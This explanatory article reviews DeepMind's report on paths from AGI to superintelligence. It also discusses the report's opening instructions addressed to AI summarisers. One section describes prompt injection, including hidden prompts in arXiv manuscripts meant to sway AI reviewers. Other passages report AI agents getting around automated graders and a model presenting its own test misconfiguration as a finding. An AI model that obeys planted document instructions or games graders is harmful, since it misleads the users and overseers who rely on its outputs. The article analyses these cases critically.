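# Google DeepMind's "From AGI to ASI": four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence

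## What is the paper, and who wrote it?

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a report of about 60 pages by fourteen researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The authors assume that human-level AI will arrive and consider how AI might develop after that. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means a system that outperforms very large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The authors submitted the report to the preprint server arXiv on 12 June 2026, the date also given on DeepMind's page for it. The report opens, unusually, with instructions for any AI system that a reader might ask for a summary. The authors changed several of their arguments in a revision dated 11 November 2026.

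"From AGI to ASI" asks what would follow AGI, a question that does not depend on when AGI arrives. The paper's calculations are more tied to the present, because they extend today's growth in computing power to the end of this decade.

In the abstract, Genewein and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out AI progress continuing to accelerate over the next years. If it does, they write, society might face a series of great changes across many areas of science and technology, rather than the single change commonly expected when AGI arrives. This is a weak claim about likelihood, since many improbable things are hard to rule out. It is more useful as advice about planning, because a government that prepares for a single change would be poorly prepared for a series of them.

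### How developers build today's systems

Following the argument requires some knowledge of how current AI works. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most such models use a design called the transformer. In pretraining, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, most of it human writing, and have it predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If the network gave the actual next token probability *p*, its error on that token is −log *p*. Using natural logarithms, the error is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred, so confident mistakes produce large errors. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict well, the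 network has to learn grammar, facts, and a good deal of reasoning.

Developers then adjust the pretrained model, partly by further training on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes whatever earned the reward more likely next time. For a programming task, the reward might be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Developers need only a way to score attempts, so a model can in principle learn things that no person ever wrote down. The parameters normally stay frozen after this stage, so a model doesn't store what it learns from one person's problem in its parameters for use on the next person's. Getting systems to learn continually is one of the main aims of current research.

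A trained model can give better answers without changing its parameters if it uses more test-time compute, which is the computation it does while answering. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many attempts and pick the best. This makes each answer more expensive for the developer.

An agent is a model that takes actions as well as answering questions. Ordinary software passes the model's output to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, then feeds the results back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or the model stops without finishing it. A developer can run thousands of agents at once, all copies of one model with different instructions.

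All of this depends on compute, the field's word for computing power, which researchers usually count in arithmetic operations. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so forecasters prefer to talk about effective compute, which includes both hardware and algorithmic gains. If a laboratory doubles its chips and finds a training method that needs half the computation, its effective compute quadruples.

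### Four paths and seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues describe four paths from AGI to ASI. In the first, developers keep increasing model size, data and computing power, and this is enough to take AI past human level. In the second, researchers change how AI systems learn or compute, by extending current methods or replacing them. In the third, many AGI agents coordinate, by design or through markets, and form a collective that can do what no single agent could, much like a company. The fourth is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more.

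The authors expect these paths to run in parallel. They also say that forecasters can fit a model to past data only for the first. Recursive self-improvement has no historical precedent, they call the effects of a true paradigm shift near impossible to predict, and they describe how new abilities emerge in large groups of interacting agents as poorly understood. The quantitative part of the report therefore covers only the first path, and the rest relies on analogy and theory.

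The paths also overlap. Running a million copies of an AGI takes compute, which belongs to the first path, but whether they achieve more than one copy does depends on how they organise, which belongs to the third. When a model uses extra computation to improve its answers and developers train its successor on them, they are both scaling up data and practising a mild form of recursive self-improvement, as the authors note. The four headings are more useful for organising the discussion than as rival predictions, and evidence for one path will often support another.

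Against the paths the authors set seven bottlenecks:

- the data wall
- demand for money and natural resources that grows too fast
- a neural paradigm that proves insufficient
- research that gets harder
- the abstraction barrier
- the Evaluation Problem
- deliberate slowdown

"From AGI to ASI" weighs each obstacle to progress against forces that might overcome it. It leaves as an open research question whether each one would stop progress for years or only slow it.

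### The authors and their forerunners

The idea that machines might far surpass people is older than the technology described above. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". This is the fourth path in its simplest form, and it remains the best-known argument that superintelligence might quickly follow human-level AI. The argument leaves open how much each round of improvement would yield and what resources it would take, and most of the later dispute is about those quantities.

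Two of the fourteen authors, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, did much of the theoretical work that followed. Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run, and set it out in a 2005 book. Hutter and Legg then used it in 2007 to define a measure of intelligence that applies to any agent, human or machine. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese press account of the June version, Hutter supervised Legg's doctorate, and Legg's thesis, eighteen years before the report, was titled *Machine Super Intelligence*. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind and is now its chief AGI scientist, according to the newsletter essay *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*.

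This history is a good reason to take the report seriously, since few people have thought about the subject for as long. It also means that the framework comes largely from the authors' own earlier work. The scale on which they place AGI and ASI is named after two of them, and its endpoint is Hutter's agent. Another author, Alexander Lerchner, formulated the abstraction barrier. Allan Dafoe wrote the 2015 work on competition between states that the authors use to explain why a deliberate slowdown might fail. Fourteen other people would probably have drawn up a somewhat different list, though that doesn't make the arguments wrong. Most of the authors also work for a company that is trying to build what they describe. The authors are fairly open about the weak points of their theory, and concede that modern AI arguably did not come mainly from it.

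The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide audience, considered five paths: artificial intelligence, emulating a whole human brain on a computer, biologically enhancing human cognition, linking brains directly to computers, and improving networks and organisations of people. In 2014 it was far from obvious which would lead to superintelligence first, so a survey had to include the biological ones.

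Genewein and colleagues start after Bostrom's first route has reached human level, and all four of their paths continue it. Bostrom's networks and organisations return in the third path, with AI agents in place of people. None of the four paths is biological, and the paper's list of the advantages of digital minds suggests why. A computer program can run faster on a faster machine, and its owner can copy it perfectly, memories included, neither of which is possible with a brain, even an enhanced one.

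### What changed between June and November

The November revision's most visible addition to the June version is Cognitive Industrialization, the paper's term for today's AI abilities becoming a cheap, standardised commodity. The concept shifts some attention away from ever smarter systems. An economy could industrialise cognition, with large effects on work and prices, even if no model became smarter than today's best.

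The authors also lowered their estimate of how much effective compute could grow by the end of the decade, from 10,000-fold in June to 1,000-fold in November. Much of the scaling argument depends on this number. The June version uses a growth rate of about ten times a year, which gives 10,000-fold growth in four years. Growing 1,000-fold over the same four years requires about 5.6 times a year. Researchers usually measure such growth in factors of ten, and by that measure the estimate fell by a quarter, from four to three.

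The revision also drops an example from the June version, in which Genewein and colleagues imagined 1,000 copies of an AGI growing tenfold in number every year, to 100 million after five years. Journalists picked up the example, and 新智元 claimed in its headline that 100 million human-level AIs are a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues still argue that if individual systems stall near human level while effective compute keeps growing, developers could run millions of AGIs, or more, within a few years. Unlike the June headlines, the revision leaves open whether that many AGIs would amount to a superintelligence, treating this as a question about which kinds of problem a group can divide up.

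The order of the paths also changed. In June, recursive self-improvement came third and groups of agents fourth, and in November the two swapped places. This matters little, since the authors expect all four paths to run at once, but it puts recursive self-improvement, the most dramatic scenario, after the discussion of the ingredients it would need.

Press reports in June correctly counted six bottlenecks, since the table in the earlier text has six rows. The revision adds a seventh by treating the Evaluation Problem, the lack of a fast and reliable way to measure general ability above human level, as a bottleneck in its own right. The authors support it with incidents from 2026 in which groups of AI agents found ways around automated graders. The earlier text already contains the three kinds of recursive self-improvement, which the authors model on genetic, cultural and cooperative evolution.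 It lists four mechanisms (better code, better hardware, better data and division of labour) and sorts them under three headings, with code and hardware together as the machine's equivalent of genes.

Among the smaller edits, the revised definition of ASI is more demanding because it adds a speed requirement, while the abstract's wording is slightly firmer. The June abstract states that continued acceleration "could imply" that the picture of a single great change is inaccurate, and the November abstract changes "could" to "would". Where the two versions differ, the later one gives the authors' current position.

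On 19 November 2026, eight days after the revision, first author Genewein published a version for general readers, *What comes after AGI?* (2026), through the DeepMind Institute. The essay presents the paths in the same order as the November revision, after a section on cognitive industrialization. Curi reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (2026) that the institute opened on 16 September as a forum for researchers from Google, DeepMind and elsewhere, and that it aims to make academic work accessible to the public. In the subtitle, Genewein describes the period beyond AGI as a subject moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research and questions of governance.

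## Why does it open with instructions for AI readers?

Genewein and colleagues put two paragraphs headed "Summary Instructions" before their introduction. They address the first to people and encourage them to ask an AI assistant for a summary that suits their interests and background. They also suggest asking how well the arguments have aged. Anyone who prefers a fixed summary, or has no AI assistant, can read the authors' own summary at the back, before a glossary.

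"From AGI to ASI" gives only one reason, "technological progress", but there are other possible ones. A 60-page report on a field that changes every month goes out of date quickly, and an economist will want different parts of it from a chip designer. An AI assistant can write each of them an up-to-date summary when they ask.

### What the authors want in a summary

In the second paragraph, the authors address the AI. They ask it to start with their informal definitions of AGI and ASI, then give digital minds' six advantages that grow with computing power, from faster input to perfect copying, without combining them into fewer bullet points. After that, it should summarise the four paths and mention that they don't exclude each other and may run in parallel.

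The next request is much harder to meet. The AI is asked to list every bottleneck, again without shortening the list, and explain how each one would or wouldn't affect each path. That takes 28 judgements, since there are seven bottlenecks and four paths, and the authors don't supply all of them. Their table of bottlenecks isn't divided by path. The text does cover some pairs. Rising costs, for example, could be a major bottleneck if progress relies only on scaling, but a marginal one if better algorithms drive it. An AI would have to work out many of the other pairs itself, and a reader couldn't easily tell which judgements were the authors' own. The authors' fixed summary doesn't meet this request either, because it lists eleven frictions under the four paths but omits deliberate slowdown.

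The AI should then stress that the effect of each bottleneck is an open research question, summarise the report's other open questions, and point to later work that has made significant progress on them. It should finish with what has happened on each path since publication, a new estimate of how much each bottleneck matters, and the report's widely accepted shortcomings, caveats and oversights.

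These last requests are unusual because an abstract normally contains only what its authors knew and chose to say when they published. "From AGI to ASI" asks AI assistants to add later findings and criticism. An assistant can do this properly only if it can search for recent work, because its parameters contain nothing from after its training. An assistant that can't search may still write a confident update. In the first weeks after publication, no shortcoming had had time to become "widely accepted", so an AI had to either skip that request or invent a consensus.

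In "From AGI to ASI", the authors ask AI readers to include every advantage of digital minds, but not the table of limits, such as the speed of light and the time that physical experiments take. An AI that followed the instructions closely could list six ways in which computers outdo brains without mentioning that the authors expect superintelligence to be far from all-powerful. The instructions also omit the working assumption that people will largely solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The authors say this is not a light assumption. Their fixed summary covers the limits but leaves out the assumption.

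### Visible and hidden instructions

Text written to influence AI readers has a bad reputation because of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document so that an AI reading it will obey them as if they came from its user. This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably tell them apart.

In July 2025 the news magazine *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding such instructions in manuscripts on arXiv, aimed at reviewers who let an AI do their reviewing. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counts 18 of these manuscripts and sorts the prompts into four types, from simple commands to write a positive review to detailed frameworks for evaluating the paper. One defence is that the prompts were traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The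 paper rejects this because the prompts consistently favoured the people who planted them. That seems right, since a trap would work just as well if it made the AI insert an odd word. The paper suggests that motives probably varied, from copying without much thought to calculated manipulation. Publishers also had inconsistent rules on AI in peer review. Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it.

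The "Summary Instructions" rely on the same mechanism as hidden prompts, but anyone can read them. A reader can compare them with what the assistant produced and tell the assistant to ignore them. A reviewer can't do this with a hidden prompt, and an author could delete the prompt before publication. Genewein and colleagues also ask for criticism, whereas the hidden prompts were meant to get a better review.

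The opening instructions rely on AI assistants following orders they find inside documents, a weakness known as vulnerability to prompt injection. "From AGI to ASI" lists this weakness among the problems that might force major changes to today's AI. It cites earlier work by Genewein suggesting that the weakness may be unavoidable in the best possible predictors, if they learn from data whose character keeps changing. Such a predictor has to adjust quickly to whatever it has just read, and an attacker can exploit this. Developers therefore try to train assistants to disregard such orders, so an assistant with good defences might ignore the paper's instructions unless its user tells it to follow them.

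People were writing for AI readers before 2026. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen published a book, *GOAT*, with a chatbot that readers could question about it. In 2024 the programmer Jeremy Howard proposed that websites carry a file called llms.txt, a short guide to the site for language models. Genewein and colleagues go further by specifying what a good answer contains and asking the AI to point out their mistakes. They are addressing an assistant that will summarize the paper for a human reader, so Lanham's claim in *DeepMind's Map to Superintelligence* that the instructions are a sign that researchers are now "writing documentation for their own successors" seems overblown.

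### How faithful are AI summaries of research?

The idea depends on AI summarising research accurately, and there is some evidence that it doesn't always do so. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the originals supported. For example, if a trial found that a drug helped the patients who took part, a summary might say that the drug works. Most of the models overgeneralised in this way even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by people.

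The models were also nearly twice as likely to overgeneralise when the prompt told them to avoid inaccuracies as when it only asked for a summary. This casts some doubt on Genewein and colleagues' assumption that careful instructions produce a better summary. But their instructions are mostly about what to cover, and it is easier to check that a list has seven items than that a sentence doesn't overstate the evidence.

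The models in this study were current in early 2025. Far more capable ones have replaced them, so the percentages probably don't describe today's assistants. But the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, so it isn't safe to assume that greater general ability fixed the problem.

### How published summaries compare

Several people and companies have published summaries of the report that can be compared with the authors' requests. AI寒武纪 wrote *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告* for a Chinese financial news site. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, published *What Is Google DeepMind's AGI-to-ASI Paper?* Lanham's piece and a review by ArXivIQ are newsletters. All four describe the June version, which had six bottlenecks.

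| Summary | Definition of AGI | Digital advantages | Paths | Bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI寒武纪 | Median human on most cognitive tasks | All six | All four, in parallel | All six |
| MindStudio | Any cognitive task a human can do | None | All four, overlapping | None |
| Lanham | Median human across all tasks | Three | None | None |
| ArXivIQ | "Human-level" only | Two, in passing | Three of four | Two of six by name |

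It isn't clear how much AI these writers used, so the comparison doesn't test AI summaries, but it does suggest that the paper's authors had reason to worry about their lists. Only AI寒武纪 includes them in full. Lanham discusses the message to AI readers at length but then reduces the six advantages to three, which the authors had asked AI readers not to do.

Some errors are easy to catch. MindStudio dates the paper to early 2025, more than a year too early, and names GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 as current frontier models. It also tells readers that the path through groups of agents is the most relevant to them, and ends by recommending its own product for building such groups.

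Almost any reader would miss other errors. ArXivIQ cites a 2024 paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues as evidence that models degenerate when developers train them only on their own output. Genewein and colleagues cite the same paper as an example of synthetic data put to good use. The paper found that models got worse when synthetic data replaced real data, but not when it was added to real data. ArXivIQ is right about the first finding, but its readers will think Genewein and colleagues are more pessimistic about synthetic data than they are. To notice this, a reader would have to find the citation in the report and then open the cited paper.

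The summaries also drop hedges, much as the models did in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The paper's abstract is cautious about whether to expect one big change or a series of them, but ArXivIQ calls a single sudden change "highly unlikely". The usability expert Jakob Nielsen, who turned the report into a 31-page comic book in 2026, tells readers to expect a sequence of accelerating transformations.

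Nielsen's version, written for people who design software interfaces, is a good example of the tailoring that the report invites. Designers will get more from it than from a general summary, and Nielsen openly states that its last ten pages, on what the report means for them, don't come directly from the report. But Nielsen also describes the report's core idea as superintelligence in the form of a collective rather than a single mind, while the report leaves open whether an ASI is one system or many. The change happens to suit Nielsen's argument that designers will soon have to build ways of governing populations of agents. An AI that tailors a summary to its user could make the same kind of change, and that user would be the least likely to object.

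ArXivIQ does better on criticism. Its reviewer calls the assumption that people will solve alignment highly optimistic, and argues that alignment problems would also hold back capabilities, because nobody could trust an unsafe system to do research on its own. "From AGI to ASI" concedes much of this in its list of open questions, but an AI that kept strictly to the paper's instructions might never have mentioned the criticism.

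### Is it a good idea?

The main benefit is real, because an assistant that reads the current text will find the bottleneck added in November, which all the published summaries miss. That revision also shows that the authors still do some of the updating themselves.

The drawback is that the authors influence the summary of their own report, and most people ask for a summary because they don't have time to read 60 pages and check it. Anyone who opens the report can easily see the instructions, but someone who only gives an assistant the link may never learn that the authors influenced the answer. The updates are even harder to check because the report contains nothing to compare them with. A cautious reader could use the authors' fixed summary for the report's contents and ask the AI only for later developments, with a named source for each.

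"From AGI to ASI" describes that fixed summary as written by people. Near the end, its authors say they wrote more than 90% of the whole report from scratch, with no direct involvement of a language model. In November they added an exception for correcting typos and minor grammatical errors. For the rest, they used a model to polish the wording and to draft sentences or parts of paragraphs. They also used models to discuss the structure, check for completeness, write simulated critical reviews, help with literature reviews and tidy the bibliography. The percentage therefore covers only the wording, not how far models influenced which papers the authors read or which objections they answered. In a survey of a whole field, those choices matter at least as much as who wrote the sentences.

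## What does the paper mean by AGI and superintelligence?

"From AGI to ASI" defines an AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and an ASI as one that outperforms very large groups of experts on virtually all of them. Both definitions are deliberately informal. Genewein and colleagues favour a theoretical measure on which intelligence is a continuum, so they think the exact thresholds matter little. Informal definitions are reasonable for a survey of possible futures, but they make it hard to decide whether a particular system qualifies.

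### Human-level AI

*From AGI to ASI* equates what it calls AGI with "Competent AGI", a level on a scale that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in a 2023 paper. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both papers. The scale sorts AI systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks they do that well). A Competent system is at least as good as the median skilled adult. An Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the scale's table, which lists AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as superhuman but narrow.

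The word "skilled" matters a lot because it means Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. An AI translating from Japanese, for example, has to match the median person who can translate Japanese. Genewein and colleagues refer only to the median human, who knows no Japanese. They presumably intend the stricter comparison, since they cite Competent AGI, but they don't say so.

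It is also unclear how many tasks count as "most". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify these systems, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five levels, based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered. Gabriel and thirteen others wrote "From AGI to ASI", which doesn't use this five-level scale.

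On any reading, an AGI wouldn't resemble an average person. Current models are already superhuman in many respects, so by the time their weaker abilities reach the human median, their stronger ones will be far above it. "From AGI to ASI" therefore predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks.

### How high is the bar for superintelligence?

"From AGI to ASI" describes a hypothetical contest for ASI. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology, textbooks and other cultural products available in 2010. It must also take less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". The summary at the back of the paper is vaguer and describes thousands of experts working for years.

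A large group isn't always better than one person. For example, ten thousand people voting on chess moves would probably lose to a grandmaster. "From AGI to ASI" therefore counts the best result such a group could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size.

"From AGI to ASI" fixes the group's technology at 2010 levels because people with better tools can do more. A system that outperformed every research institute of 2026 might not outperform those of 2040. In the extreme case, a group could solve any problem by building an ASI and asking it for the answer, so no system could ever count as superintelligent. According to the paper, a group with 2010 technology couldn't build an ASI in ten years. The paper doesn't otherwise explain the choice of year, but 2010 is two years before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in neural networks.

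The AGI threshold has no such protection, because "From AGI to ASI" sets it at the level of "today's humans" without specifying whether they have AI assistants. A median person with a good AI assistant can do much more than one without.

The history of machine learning gives an idea of how demanding the contest is. In 2010 few researchers in the field worked on neural networks. Over the next ten years, the field grew to tens of thousands of researchers and produced AlexNet, the Go program AlphaGo, the transformer, the first large language models and the version of AlphaFold that made protein structure prediction accurate. A group of 20,000 people working for ten years would do 200,000 person-years of research. An ASI starting from what people knew in 2010 would have to get further in one year than that group would in ten. The group might do better than the real field did, because real laboratories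 compete, keep secrets and repeat each other's work. But the real field could buy faster chips every year, while the group would have to design its own. The real field didn't build a superintelligence in that decade, which is some support for the paper's judgement that the group couldn't either.

The ASI would also need to do as well in cancer research, contract law, bridge design and almost everything else. AlphaFold and AlphaGo therefore don't count, however far they exceed people at predicting protein structures or playing Go. "From AGI to ASI" reserves the term for *general* intelligence above the human level, since computers have long been superhuman at single tasks such as arithmetic.

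The speed requirement is harder to defend for tasks that involve waiting. Suppose it takes an 18-month trial to show that an Alzheimer's drug slows decline. An ASI might choose a much better drug than the experts would, but it couldn't finish the trial in a tenth of the time. Genewein and colleagues list the duration of physical experiments among the limits on superintelligence, so the factor of ten presumably applies only to time spent thinking.

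"From AGI to ASI" also considers a definition called "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. The paper rejects this definition partly because it may be much harder to meet. In chess, for example, a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but for some years afterwards a person working with a computer could still beat a computer playing alone. If people can keep improving the performance of very capable AI systems in the same way, a system could far outperform human groups and still not count as superintelligent.

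They also object that the name is misleading. Even if people could add nothing useful to a powerful ASI's thinking, someone would still have to use it to produce things people find worthwhile. But I think the rejected definition has the advantage that researchers could test it by running the system with and without human help, whereas nobody can assemble the experts of 2010 for a comparison.

### Six advantages of digital minds

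The gap between one median person and tens of thousands of experts seems less absurd given how computers differ from brains. Genewein and colleagues say an AI has six advantages over a brain because it is a program, and that all six grow with computing power.

The first advantage listed is input and output speed. A language model can take in several books in seconds, and more computing power lets it take in more. In the physical world, the benefit depends on having sensors and machinery that can keep up. The second advantage, internal processing speed, can grow in two ways. A faster computer gets through a chain of reasoning sooner, while a larger one can follow many lines of reasoning at once. A brain can't do either, though the returns may diminish. The third advantage, memory, covers both what a system can keep in mind while working and what it retains from training. Today's models have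 memorised large parts of the internet, and "From AGI to ASI" finds no sign that this is close to the technical limit.

The fourth advantage is independence from particular hardware. Programs have this inherently, but it becomes more valuable as computers improve. An AI could move to a faster or more efficient machine, perhaps while running, or spread its parts over several kinds of hardware. The fifth advantage is lossless copying, which includes memories as well as code. A company that has trained one good specialist can run as many copies as its hardware allows, then halt them without losing anything.

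Shared experience is the sixth. Developers can store whatever an AI saw and did, and use it to train others. Identical copies can share more directly by averaging the adjustments each would make to its parameters, so that they all learn from what each has done. More computing power allows more copies to gather experience and provides more capacity to learn from it. "From AGI to ASI" cautions that watching somebody else's decisions isn't always enough to learn how to make them. If a doctor chose treatments partly by how ill the patients looked, and the records omit this, an AI trained on those records could draw the wrong conclusions about which treatments work.

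"From AGI to ASI" acknowledges that people also benefit from faster computers, but expects AI systems to benefit disproportionately. It also concedes that digital systems have some disadvantages. Analog computation, which works with continuous physical quantities instead of ones and zeros, could in principle use less energy. Digital systems also have to convert signals to and from digital form whenever they deal with the physical world.

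Another objection comes from Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, who treats the narrowness of human communication as a strength in his 2024 book *The Atomic Human*. Lawrence compares how much a mind can process with how fast it can take in and send out information. The ratio is very high for people, who think far more than they can say. To communicate, a person has to compress ideas into a few words and guess what the listener already knows, which requires deep models of the world and of other minds. A machine that can transmit everything may never need such models, and so may never learn to form them. If Lawrence is right, the first advantage on the paper's list is also a handicap.

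"From AGI to ASI" replies that training on human data seems to give models some grasp of human abstractions, but leaves open whether this is enough. Another reply is that a network trained on trillions of words has far too few parameters to store them all, so it has to find patterns that summarise them. This is also a bottleneck, though it has nothing to do with communication. But most of what the network compresses is text in which people have already done the abstracting, so this doesn't show that it could form abstractions from raw data.

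### Uneven abilities and rival definitions

Genewein and colleagues have no name for the very wide range of systems between AGI and ASI. This range includes a system at expert level in every field, which they accept would arguably be a form of superintelligence. It also includes a system better than every individual person at everything, which Morris and colleagues do call superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues say they don't need finer distinctions, but a government might, because a system as good as the best lawyers, programmers and chemists could transform an economy long before it outperformed whole research fields.

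A single scale also fits poorly with what researchers call jaggedness. AI systems excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Genewein and colleagues accept that both abilities and progress may be jagged. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several models and finds that the models have broadly the same strengths and weaknesses. Factual knowledge, language and social cognition are among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) are among the weakest. The models differ more in overall level than in the order of their strengths, which suggests that a better model may keep much the same weaknesses.

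*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes jaggedness to missing abilities, above all metacognition, which means monitoring one's own performance and adjusting in response. For example, a student who gets a bad mark can work harder, and people who notice their mistakes can recover from them even if they are worse at each step. The paper also lists understanding people's minds and feelings among the things models do poorly, which seems to conflict with the high scores for social cognition. This may be because answering a question about a social situation is easier than handling one.

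Rival definitions deal with uneven abilities more explicitly. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people and awards up to 10% for each of ten abilities. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Because an AGI needs 100%, strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, concludes that the systems tested in 2025 don't meet this definition because their abilities are too uneven. A system with the same gap might pass under the looser standard of "most cognitive tasks".

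Any total still hides how the marks are distributed. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), GPT-4 scored 100 in four areas of general knowledge and 0 in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80, but its geometric mean, the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together, is only 6.3. Strictly, the geometric mean should be zero because one of the scores is zero, so the 6.3 depends on the small number used in place of that zero. GPT-5 scored 50 in culture, and its geometric mean is 87.1, close to its ordinary average of 90. The geometric mean is good at exposing a serious weakness, but it can make a model that lacks one ability look as if it lacks nearly all of them.

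DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the 2023 levels and proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should be able to match. Such a list would make the phrase "most cognitive tasks" in DeepMind's definition clearer.

### Where do the models of late 2026 stand?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models with people by giving the models its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. A model's score is the share of items it satisfied on the checklist Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). If a model scored 100%, Epoch would be content to automate the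 task.

In that October round, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. That score doesn't measure how close they were to replacing a person, because the items they satisfied may have been the easier ones, and someone would still have had to find and fix the mistakes. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, the kind of mistake that better metacognition would prevent.

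Epoch published another round in November, with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose 17 points in about a month, so the remaining gap may soon close. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

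Which model ranks first depends on the tasks tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, despite its weakness in software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. The earlier GPT-6 Astra was similarly uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Neither Kan and colleagues' 206 tasks nor Epoch's 11 are a fair sample of everything people do with their minds.

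Whether today's models count as AGI therefore depends largely on the comparison group. The median person has no training in AI research and would probably do badly on Epoch's tasks too. If "median human" is taken literally and the tasks are limited to computer work, the best models of late 2026 plausibly qualify already. They fall short of skilled adults, at least if Epoch's results are typical. Genewein and colleagues take the stricter view, since they describe current models as not yet general enough.

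On a few individual problems, models have arguably passed even the bar for ASI. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. This conjecture is about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Computer scientists had relied on it for about 25 years without settling it, and most of them believed it was true, though far fewer than tens of thousands had worked on it. Under the paper's definition, neither this result nor AlphaFold's success with proteins makes a system superintelligent, because an ASI has to perform at this level in virtually every field.

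## What does theory say about the limits of intelligence?

Genewein and colleagues base their scale of intelligence on the Legg-Hutter score, a formula that ranks agents by how well they would do on average across all the tasks a computer could generate. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is at the top of the scale. They use the score as a guide rather than a literal measure, and expect even a superintelligence to fall short of AIXI.

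### Scoring an agent on every computable task

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal idea of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An environment can be a game, a maze or a job. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and numerical rewards. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could describe, even if chance plays a part in it, and cap the total reward in each at 1. The score of an agent π is

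Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all these environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A very short program can print a trillion zeros, so that string has low complexity. The results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results can reproduce them. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would have an infinite total.

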